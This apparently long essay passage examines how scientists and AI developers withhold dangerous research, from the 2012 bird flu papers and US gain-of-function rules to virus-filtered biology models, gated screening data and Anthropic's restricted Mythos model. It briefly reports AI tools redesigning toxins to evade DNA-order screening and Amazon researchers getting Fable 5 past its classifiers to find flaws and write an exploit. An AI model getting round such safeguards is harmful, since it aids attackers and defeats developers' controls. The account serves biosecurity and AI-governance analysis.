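The government never found a way to give the full papers only to those who needed them. Vaccine developers, other flu researchers and health laboratories in countries with infected poultry would have wanted to know which mutations to look for. That could easily have meant hundreds of people in dozens of countries, and someone would have had to vet them and stop them from sharing the papers. One team worked in the Netherlands and the journals had readers everywhere, so no authority was both able and willing to decide who qualified, as *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out.

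Any such list would also have been politically awkward. Fouchier had started with a virus from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing flu samples in 2007 because it thought richer countries were getting the benefits. WHO members had negotiated an agreement on sharing only months before the dispute. Barring Indonesian scientists from reading about their own country's virus would have given Indonesia a good reason to stop sharing again.

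American law offered few ways to restrict research results short of classifying them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left the results of basic research either freely publishable or classified. It was too late to classify the H5N1 results, because the researchers had done the work in ordinary university laboratories. Export controls were the possible exception. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April.

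The experiment was also no longer much of a secret by then. Fouchier had described it to a hall full of flu researchers, and editors, reviewers and board members had seen the manuscripts.

However, the board had also changed its mind about the papers. Fouchier clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it, and the board learned that some of the mutations were already present in wild birds, which made the details more useful for surveillance. The board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse. We can't tell how the vote would have gone if a good system for restricted access had existed.

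The researchers' moratorium was more successful than the redaction. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they extended it from the original 60 days until January 2013. Few laboratories could do these experiments, and the signers included the two researchers best known for them, so most of the researchers who mattered most had agreed. Because everyone stopped at once, nobody gained a lead. Cheating would also have been hard, since anyone who kept working would eventually have had to publish to get credit. But the signers gave up only time. They expected to resume, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their discoveries.

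### A toxin with its gene left out

A different paper shows that redaction can work for a while. In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they thought was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism. Existing antitoxins did not seem to stop it, so they consulted federal agencies and published without the gene sequence, which they planned to release once there was a treatment.

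The secret lasted about fourteen months, until a team led by scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published a draft of the bacterium's genome, including the toxin gene, in December 2014. In 2015 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin did neutralize it.

| | The flu papers | The botulinum papers |
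|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to withhold | A government board, against the authors' wishes | The authors themselves |
| What they would withhold | The mutations and methods | One gene sequence |
| What readers would lose | Much of the scientific finding | Little that a doctor would need |
| Who else could find it | Other flu laboratories | Only people with the bacterium |
| When secrecy was to end | Never, for most readers | When a treatment existed |

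The California scientists could remove most of the danger from their botulinum paper by withholding one item. The mutations in the flu papers were both the dangerous part and the main discovery, so cutting them would have left a warning that nobody could use or check. Even the botulinum redaction made it hard for other scientists to test the claim used to justify it, that the toxin was new and untreatable, and this claim turned out to be wrong.

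### Is the research worth the risk?

Supporters of gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens argue that viruses keep mutating anyway, so it is better to learn in advance what they might become. If health officials know which mutations help bird flu spread between mammals, they can look for those mutations in samples from farms and decide which strains to prepare vaccines against. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters also argue that safer experiments can suggest a virus might become capable of causing a pandemic, but only gain-of-function experiments can prove it.

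Critics answer that surveillance and vaccines have gained little from this work. A mutation that appears in a laboratory may never appear in nature, and vaccine developers respond to viruses that are infecting people. Critics would rather spend the money on universal vaccines, faster manufacturing or experiments with weakened viruses. Some think it is unethical to create a potential pandemic virus if any safer method would bring the same benefit, because the people who might die of it never agreed to the risk.

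GAO interviewed eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them thought the advances were incremental. The eight split four to four over whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One supporter said scientists had used such methods to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly and test whether a vaccine worked. GAO chose the eight to represent a range of views, so the even split doesn't show what most biologists think.

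Estimates of the danger differ far more. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used infection records from American high-security laboratories to estimate about a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would be infected. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a highly transmissible flu would spread widely, which gave roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Because such a pandemic could kill millions of people, or even more than a billion, they considered the risk unacceptable.

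Fouchier replied that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is more than three million times lower than the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. They had used average accident rates, while he lowered his estimate for each of his laboratory's precautions, such as vaccinating the staff. Multiplying many small probabilities gives an extremely small number, but that number is right only if the precautions fail independently. A careless employee or a badly run building could defeat several at once.

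Better records of accidents would help settle this, but the Congressional Research Service found that no single organization collects them. Some accidents never become known outside the institution where they happened. None of GAO's sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts believed that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt," and another thought a laboratory accident was possible but not the only plausible explanation. The majority of a House subcommittee concluded in 2024 that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority thought a natural origin was still plausible.

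Either side could be right about the experiments and still lack a good argument about publication. Even if Fouchier's laboratory was as safe as he believed, terrorists could have copied the experiments from his paper. If accidents are the main danger, redacting the paper would have done little except discourage other laboratories from repeating the work.

### From advice to conditions on grants

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern on March 29, 2012, the day NSABB began its second meeting on the flu papers. Funding agencies had to review their projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of results, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to drugs. The government then changed the rules repeatedly.

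| Date | Measure | What it covered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Review of dual-use research | Federally funded work on 15 listed agents | Unlisted agents; private work |
| October 2014 | Pause in new funding | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Other pathogens; work without federal money |
| 2017 | Review before funding | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | Private work; agencies that never set up a review |
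| May 2024 | One combined policy | Dual-use research on a longer list of agents, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Private work |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, pending a new policy | Private work, until Congress or agencies act |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding | Seven kinds of results, in any biological agent | Private work; purely computational research |

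The 2014 pause followed safety failures, unrelated to gain-of-function research, at government laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that might have to stop. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. No other department adopted one. Projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories were among the first the department approved, but it did not publish the assessments.

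The reviews applied only to work that met a definition, and people disagreed about which work did. Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had used NIH money to put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus enter cells. Critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original and altered viruses could both infect human cells, so the experiment had not made the virus more transmissible. NIH reportedly agreed that the rules did not apply.

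Privately funded research was a larger gap. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. Stricter conditions on grants could also push some experiments into companies or abroad, where US officials would know less about them. The horsepox scientists worked in Canada with money from an American drug company, so they did not need approval from a US government funder.

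By 2022 NSABB had proposed broadening reviews to cover pathogens that kill only a small share of the people they infect, since COVID-19 had shown how much damage such a virus could do (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board had also discussed software that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster, an early sign of the dispute over biological AI models.

The 2024 policy adopted much of this. It combined the separate rules for dual-use research and pandemic pathogens, and required both institutions and funders to review the most dangerous projects. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would not learn much about the projects. Other supporters had called the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security" in an article summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School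 of Public Health.

Laboratories had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement took more than fourteen months.

### The 2026 ban

NIH had to decide which projects to suspend before detailed rules existed. Its definition, quoted by the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making the agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. NIH paused 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese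 translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) forbids federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The 2012 policy used almost the same list to decide which research on 15 agents needed review, whereas the new funding ban applies to research on any agent. It covers creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules and might escape natural defenses.

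A scientist whose proposal might fall under the ban has to go through several steps:

1. She decides whether the work could produce one of the seven results and confirms her decision in writing.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at her institution helps her assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid a forbidden result.
3. A single government review body, independent of the agency funding the work, recommends whether to fund it, normally within 90 days.
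4. If the agency does fund it, the committee checks the project at least once a year.
5. If the work starts to look like forbidden research, she stops at once and tells the funder within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report a forbidden result can lose federal grants for up to five years. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said the rules did not apply.

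NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). He argued elsewhere that funding agencies should no longer judge their own projects. That addresses a long-standing complaint about the 2017 system, in which the department that wanted to fund the work also decided whether it was safe enough.

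Lipsitch was less pleased than he had been in 2024. He said that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. She pointed out that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict the results. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

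Much depended on the detailed guidance, which agencies were supposed to issue by mid-November. Projects that NIH had paused in 2025 were to stay paused until it set its own requirements (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). NIH was also using its grants to restrict other research. In October it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said conflicted with the network's purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)).

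The gaps in the earlier rules have narrowed but remain. An institution that receives federal money for biology must now report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. One that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could hurt its chances of getting grants later. Agencies can't fund research in countries the government considers a concern, and must check safety standards in other foreign countries, but they have no control over what other governments fund. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would need new legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate, would create a board that could block federal funding, so it too would not cover privately funded work.

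The policy hardly changes what researchers can publish, and editors still make that decision 23 years after their statement. The policy suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy isn't meant to impede publication.

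### Conviction or obedience

If biologists had internalized a norm against dangerous gain-of-function work, they would avoid it even when their funders did not object. Some have shown such restraint. No agency ordered the 39 flu researchers to stop in 2012, and the California scientists left out the toxin gene on their own initiative. In 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 20 colleagues announced that they planned gain-of-function experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9, and explained why. They evidently thought they owed other people a justification. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward creating mirror organisms, publicly warned against making them, well before the US government banned funding for them.

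A dispute in 2022 is less encouraging. Boston University scientists combined parts of two versions of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result on mice. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, although the altered virus was less lethal than the original. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, so it had no obligation to tell NIH. Its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, so it had not ignored the risks. But its answer treated federal review as a condition of federal funding.

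Funders' rules also make it harder to tell whether scientists avoid risky work out of conviction. A scientist who drops a risky project in 2026 may believe it is wrong, or she may fear losing her grants for five years. The policy could even weaken whatever norm existed. Many of the scientists who had asked for stricter oversight, such as Lipsitch, now have reservations about the form it has taken, and researchers whose tuberculosis projects NIH stopped may come to see all such rules as political interference.

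Biologists seem to have internalized a more modest norm, that someone other than the experimenter should check whether dangerous work is safe. NIH first issued safety guidelines for altered DNA in the 1970s, and many universities now ask their biosafety committees to review more than the guidelines require. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed extending those guidelines to all biological hazards. Few biologists argue against having such committees. There is much less evidence that biologists believe researchers should keep dangerous results secret. The best-known disputed papers were all published, and even the botulinum gene became public within fourteen months.

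The US government could impose its rules on biologists because so many of them depend on its grants. The companies that train the largest AI models get most of their money from investors and customers, so a threat to withdraw research funding would have little effect on them. Under a similar policy for AI, the government could only encourage these companies to comply, as it does with private biology laboratories.

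## Leaving out part of the work: biological AI models

The US funding ban of July 2026 does not cover purely computational research, so scientists who build AI models for biology mostly decide for themselves what to release. Many of them work at universities and usually publish as much as they can, but some have deliberately made their models bad at anything involving dangerous viruses.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. Protein models learn from millions of known chains and can propose new ones, such as an antibody that sticks to a particular virus. Genome models do something similar with DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, Stanford University, the chipmaker Nvidia and others, learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, much as GPT-2 learned to predict the next word.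 Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model can estimate whether a mutation in a human gene is harmful and can write DNA as long as a small bacterium's genome.

A model that predicts how mutations change a virus could help someone design a vaccine, or a virus that spreads more easily. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* argues that design software poses no risk until somebody makes the protein. On this view, the best place to stop misuse is at the companies that make DNA to order, which check their customers' orders. People who also want to restrict the models doubt that these checks will always work.

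### Viruses missing from the training data

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They had done the same with the first Evo, and for Evo 2 they worked with experts who had publicly raised concerns about misuse of the first model. They then released almost everything else, including the weights, the code and the rest of the training data.

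The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from these viruses, the results were effectively random.

The company EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with its protein model ESM3. It removed viruses and other dangerous agents from the training data of the open version and kept the largest version closed. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model trained on viruses, lists another variant, in which the public website for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, won't make predictions for certain viral proteins.

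This kind of withholding is unusual because the missing sequences are in public databases, and anyone with enough skill and money can train a model on them. The developers hold back only the work of turning those sequences into a capability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that outsiders can partly restore omitted abilities in some cases, as Brixi and colleagues had warned might happen.

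The exclusion also hinders science. Evo 2 is no more useful to a researcher tracking a new strain of flu than it is to a terrorist. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a virus model called LucaVirus, says that biosafety concerns, along with technical problems, have limited what virologists can do with the ESM and Evo models. Brixi and colleagues would answer that the precaution allowed them to give away the rest. That trade is reasonable for a biologist who studies yeast or human genes, but virologists bear nearly all of the burden.

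### A paper with a gatekeeper

In late 2023 a team led by Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing the software that DNA companies use to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In computer studies, the team found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software no longer recognized them.

The team treated this as a software flaw. The team spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organizations on patches for the screening software, according to Horvitz's account, *When AI Meets Biology* (Microsoft). It published the study in *Science* in October 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

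After the patches, the team still had to decide what to do with the data and code. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity groups, some of which wanted full transparency while others wanted restraint. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Editors had faced the same problem with the bird flu papers in 2012, but this time the team itself set up a way for other scientists to get the missing details.

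It asked the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organization, to act as gatekeeper. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, which run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. A scientist who wants some of it goes through these steps:

1. She tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants the material for.
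2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. If the committee approves, she signs an agreement written for that material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS gives her the data or code.

The scheme also includes a long-term plan, which most secrets in the earlier cases lacked. The rules allow IBBIS to make material public once the risk has passed, and they set out a procedure for transferring everything to another trusted organization if IBBIS closes. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running indefinitely.

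IBBIS, the scheme's gatekeeper, isn't fully independent of the people whose results an applicant might want to challenge, because Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, works there. Horvitz mentions no deadline for decisions and no right of appeal. The scheme also becomes less secure as more people use it. If IBBIS approved 100 applicants and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 100 applicants and the 1% are invented figures, but any scheme that lets many people check a result has this problem.

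Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information, and he hopes other fields will copy it. The same team provided the clearest case of reuse so far when it published a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), in another journal and again left the sensitive data with IBBIS. For the scheme to become a norm, scientists who had no part in designing it would have to expect one another to use it.

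### What protein designers promised

The field also has a written pledge, which grew out of an AI safety meeting that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. The organizers presented the pledge at a conference in Boston in March 2024. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90 signatories that day, and Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 a week later. By April 24, 2025, there were 186.

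The list grew by about 60 names in its first week and by 32 in the next thirteen months. That looks more like colleagues signing something their friends had sent them than like a norm cascade. But the organizers wanted senior researchers who lead teams, and perhaps most of those who were interested had signed that first week.

The signatories include some of the people whose cooperation matters most. Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, who led the work on Evo 2, signed, as did Alexander Rives, one of ESM3's creators, and Horvitz and Wittmann. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design later that year, also signed. The campaign therefore had the credible insiders that Acharya considers important, and it linked caution to the older norm of openness.

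The 2024 pledge *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* contains ten commitments. One is quite precise, requiring signatories to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. The terms on releasing models may be too loose. Signatories promise to look for "all meaningful safety and security risks" and reduce them, but each chooses how to carry out the commitments, and limited release is only one possible way to reduce a risk that can't be resolved.

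The pledge also states that the benefits of sharing methods openly "strongly outweigh potential risks," and warns against using safety as an "unjustified excuse to limit open science." A signatory who concluded that her model's risks weren't meaningful could publish everything without breaking the pledge. This freedom probably made the pledge easier to sign. It also gives her colleagues little basis for objecting, although signatories do promise to report concerning research practices. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* sets out more specific recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders, drawn up at a workshop in January 2025.

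### What most developers do

Practice has changed much less than the list of signatories might suggest. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology models had any safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on access. A later count by their organization, the research group Epoch AI, covered 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports these figures:

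| | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| The most advanced general-purpose language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The bottom row represents about 17 models. Roughly six were trained on filtered data, including Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment, and again most were general-purpose language models from large companies, which restrict access to their products for several reasons.

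These percentages make the field look more careless than it is. Many biology models design drugs or enzymes, and their developers may have had little to withhold. Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to read most of the papers and had people check only the safeguards those models found, so it may have missed some. A fairer test would count only the biology models that could do serious harm. RAND, a research organization that helped produce an index of such tools, is continuing that work in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Still, the pledge had been public for six months when Epoch AI's second count began, and any effect on ordinary practice is hard to see.

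Epoch AI also found that only 23% of the models had open weights. It would have counted restricted access as a safeguard if the developers had described it as one, but very few did. Most developers who withheld their weights apparently had reasons other than safety, or never got around to posting them. In Bicchieri's terms, withholding weights is therefore a custom, and a developer who released them would not be breaking a norm.

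Some virologists who include viruses in their training data defend doing so, which is better evidence of a norm. *Protein Set Transformer* explains that only 0.2% of the viruses in its model's training data infect humans, and gives further reasons for considering the model low-risk. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* acknowledges that its training data include human pathogens, but argues that its models are much safer than Evo because they analyze sequences and don't write new ones. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, explanations like these show that researchers feel they have something to justify. A reviewer may have asked for them, but that would mean the reviewer also thought the work needed justifying.

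Epoch AI itself follows, to a small extent, the practice it measures. It removed the information about safeguards from its public database because a list of unprotected models could help someone who wants to cause harm. It still gives the information to people with a legitimate interest who ask by email.

### Grading the data

If each developer decides alone which sequences to leave out, the most permissive one sets the limit for everybody. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on the data itself at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of altering DNA. Doni Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels of control.

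| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | No restrictions |
| 1 | How viruses that infect eukaryotes are generally built | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts or escape detection | Users must also prove their identity |
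| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, also inside a secure system |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. They could train a model there but might have to leave its weights behind.

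The rules would apply only to new data, because nobody can recall sequences that thousands of laboratories have already copied. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Covering private companies would close the largest gap in the American rules on gain-of-function research. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed date and could appeal them. The controls would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

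Rediscovery is less of a problem when researchers withhold data than when they withhold models. Many groups can train a model on downloaded data, but Doni Bloomfield and colleagues point out that producing the data takes expensive experiments and specialized skill. Fewer groups can produce it, so fewer have to agree to withhold it. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controlling a small amount of data could make it safer to release models openly, which might appeal to developers who dislike restrictions on weights.

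The proposal assumes that dangerous abilities come mainly from closely related data, an assumption Doni Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully tested. Leaving viruses out of the training data for ESM3 and Evo 2 did make both models worse at tasks involving viruses. But *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that all life shares common ancestors, and nobody knows how much a model can learn about one organism from others. If it can learn a lot, controls on virus data will achieve little.

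Other proposals would control the tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, proposes matching access to each tool's level of risk and explains how to verify users. NTI plans to build a platform to show that this can work. In August 2026, RAND recommended protecting both tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

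All of these schemes need somebody to decide who is trustworthy. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) support holding back some biological models while defenders prepare. But they warn that developers could end up trusting whoever already has cloud contracts, government connections and a prestigious employer. They want access to depend on a person's role and competence, and to include scientists in the regions most likely to suffer outbreaks. Compared with a virologist at Stanford, one in a poor country may need a restricted model more urgently but find it harder to persuade a committee in Geneva or Washington that her institution is secure.

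Supporters of restricted access have partial answers. Horvitz argues that vetting applicants lets scientists repeat and extend work that would otherwise stay secret. Doni Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure system that small laboratories could use, and expect that without a planned scheme, governments will eventually rush to impose a worse one. But money from Congress would not necessarily help a laboratory in Jakarta. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that their rules can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar ones. A country whose scientists can't use the secure system would have good reason to withhold its data, as Indonesia did with its flu samples.

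## Restricted access: laboratories that hold back their strongest models

The leading AI companies withhold much more than the biologists who released Evo 2. They sell access to their models but keep the weights, the training data and most of their methods to themselves. Until 2026, they usually sold their strongest finished model to anyone who would pay. In April of that year, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to put it on general sale, mainly because the model was so good at breaking into computers.

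### A leak and a 244-page report

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible because its blogging software made uploads public by default. In a draft announcement among the files, Anthropic warned that Mythos was far ahead of other models at hacking and proposed giving defenders a head start. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so Anthropic also had practical reasons to limit the initial release.

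Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since February 24. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, the first time it had run such a check. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. It turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

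Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access to the model, which they could use only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It argued that other developers, perhaps including some who cared less about safety, would soon have similar models, and that defenders should fix what they could before then.

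Anthropic's system card for Mythos ran to 244 pages and was the first it had published for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, had not required it to hold Mythos back. The decision therefore did not commit Anthropic to holding back its next model.

### Nine weeks to a public version

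Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the Trump administration objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power and water, so the makers of the water-pump controllers would probably have had to wait for this round. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

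Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that releasing such a model to everyone would require very strong safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. A week later, Anthropic released such a model to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of the model and described the public version's safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release." Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and the last test results may have arrived in the week between the two announcements. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

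Fable 5, the public version, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to look for dangerous requests. They pass most questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5, which has some of these safeguards switched off and which Anthropic released only to members of Project Glasswing. Nine weeks after withholding a whole model, Anthropic was withholding only a few of its abilities.

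### Two weeks offline

Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic under export-control law to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

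Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that rival models could find the same flaws, and that if the government held everyone to this standard, nobody could release a new model. Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested, including some of its own weaker ones, could write the same attack. It still trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

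On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to let officials test its most capable models before release (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back (Cyber Security News, 2026).

The episode demonstrated the main advantage of restricted access, which is that a company can withdraw a running model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. It couldn't do that if they had the weights. The episode also makes Anthropic's later caution harder to interpret, because AI companies now know, like the cryptographers whom the NSA asked to cooperate in 1979, that officials may compel what they have politely requested. On June 2 President Trump had signed an order under which companies could voluntarily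 give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaimed any power to require licenses for AI models. Ten days later the government used a different law to force a model off the market.

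### Who can use Mythos now

Since October 6, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Writing attacks and testing systems with the owner's permission | The same for critical systems such as power grids, plus research on the most severe techniques |
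| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

All three levels include Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organizations had access. Six months later, a freelance bug hunter with a paid account and a passport could apply and might get an answer in two days. The system also addresses some of the fairness problems that worry biologists, since its criteria are public and applicants don't need a prestigious employer. But Anthropic makes the decisions, and rejected applicants must wait a week to reapply.

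### Did OpenAI and Google follow?

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted security specialists, in what looked like imitation. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026), Constellation Research mentioned "Anthropic envy" as one explanation but thought a safer way of releasing dangerous models was emerging.

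OpenAI seems to have made its own decision earlier, since it started its access program in February, when it was already giving a few organizations models with looser restrictions. While Anthropic had just chosen about 50 organizations, OpenAI planned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using automatic identity checks where possible. It didn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

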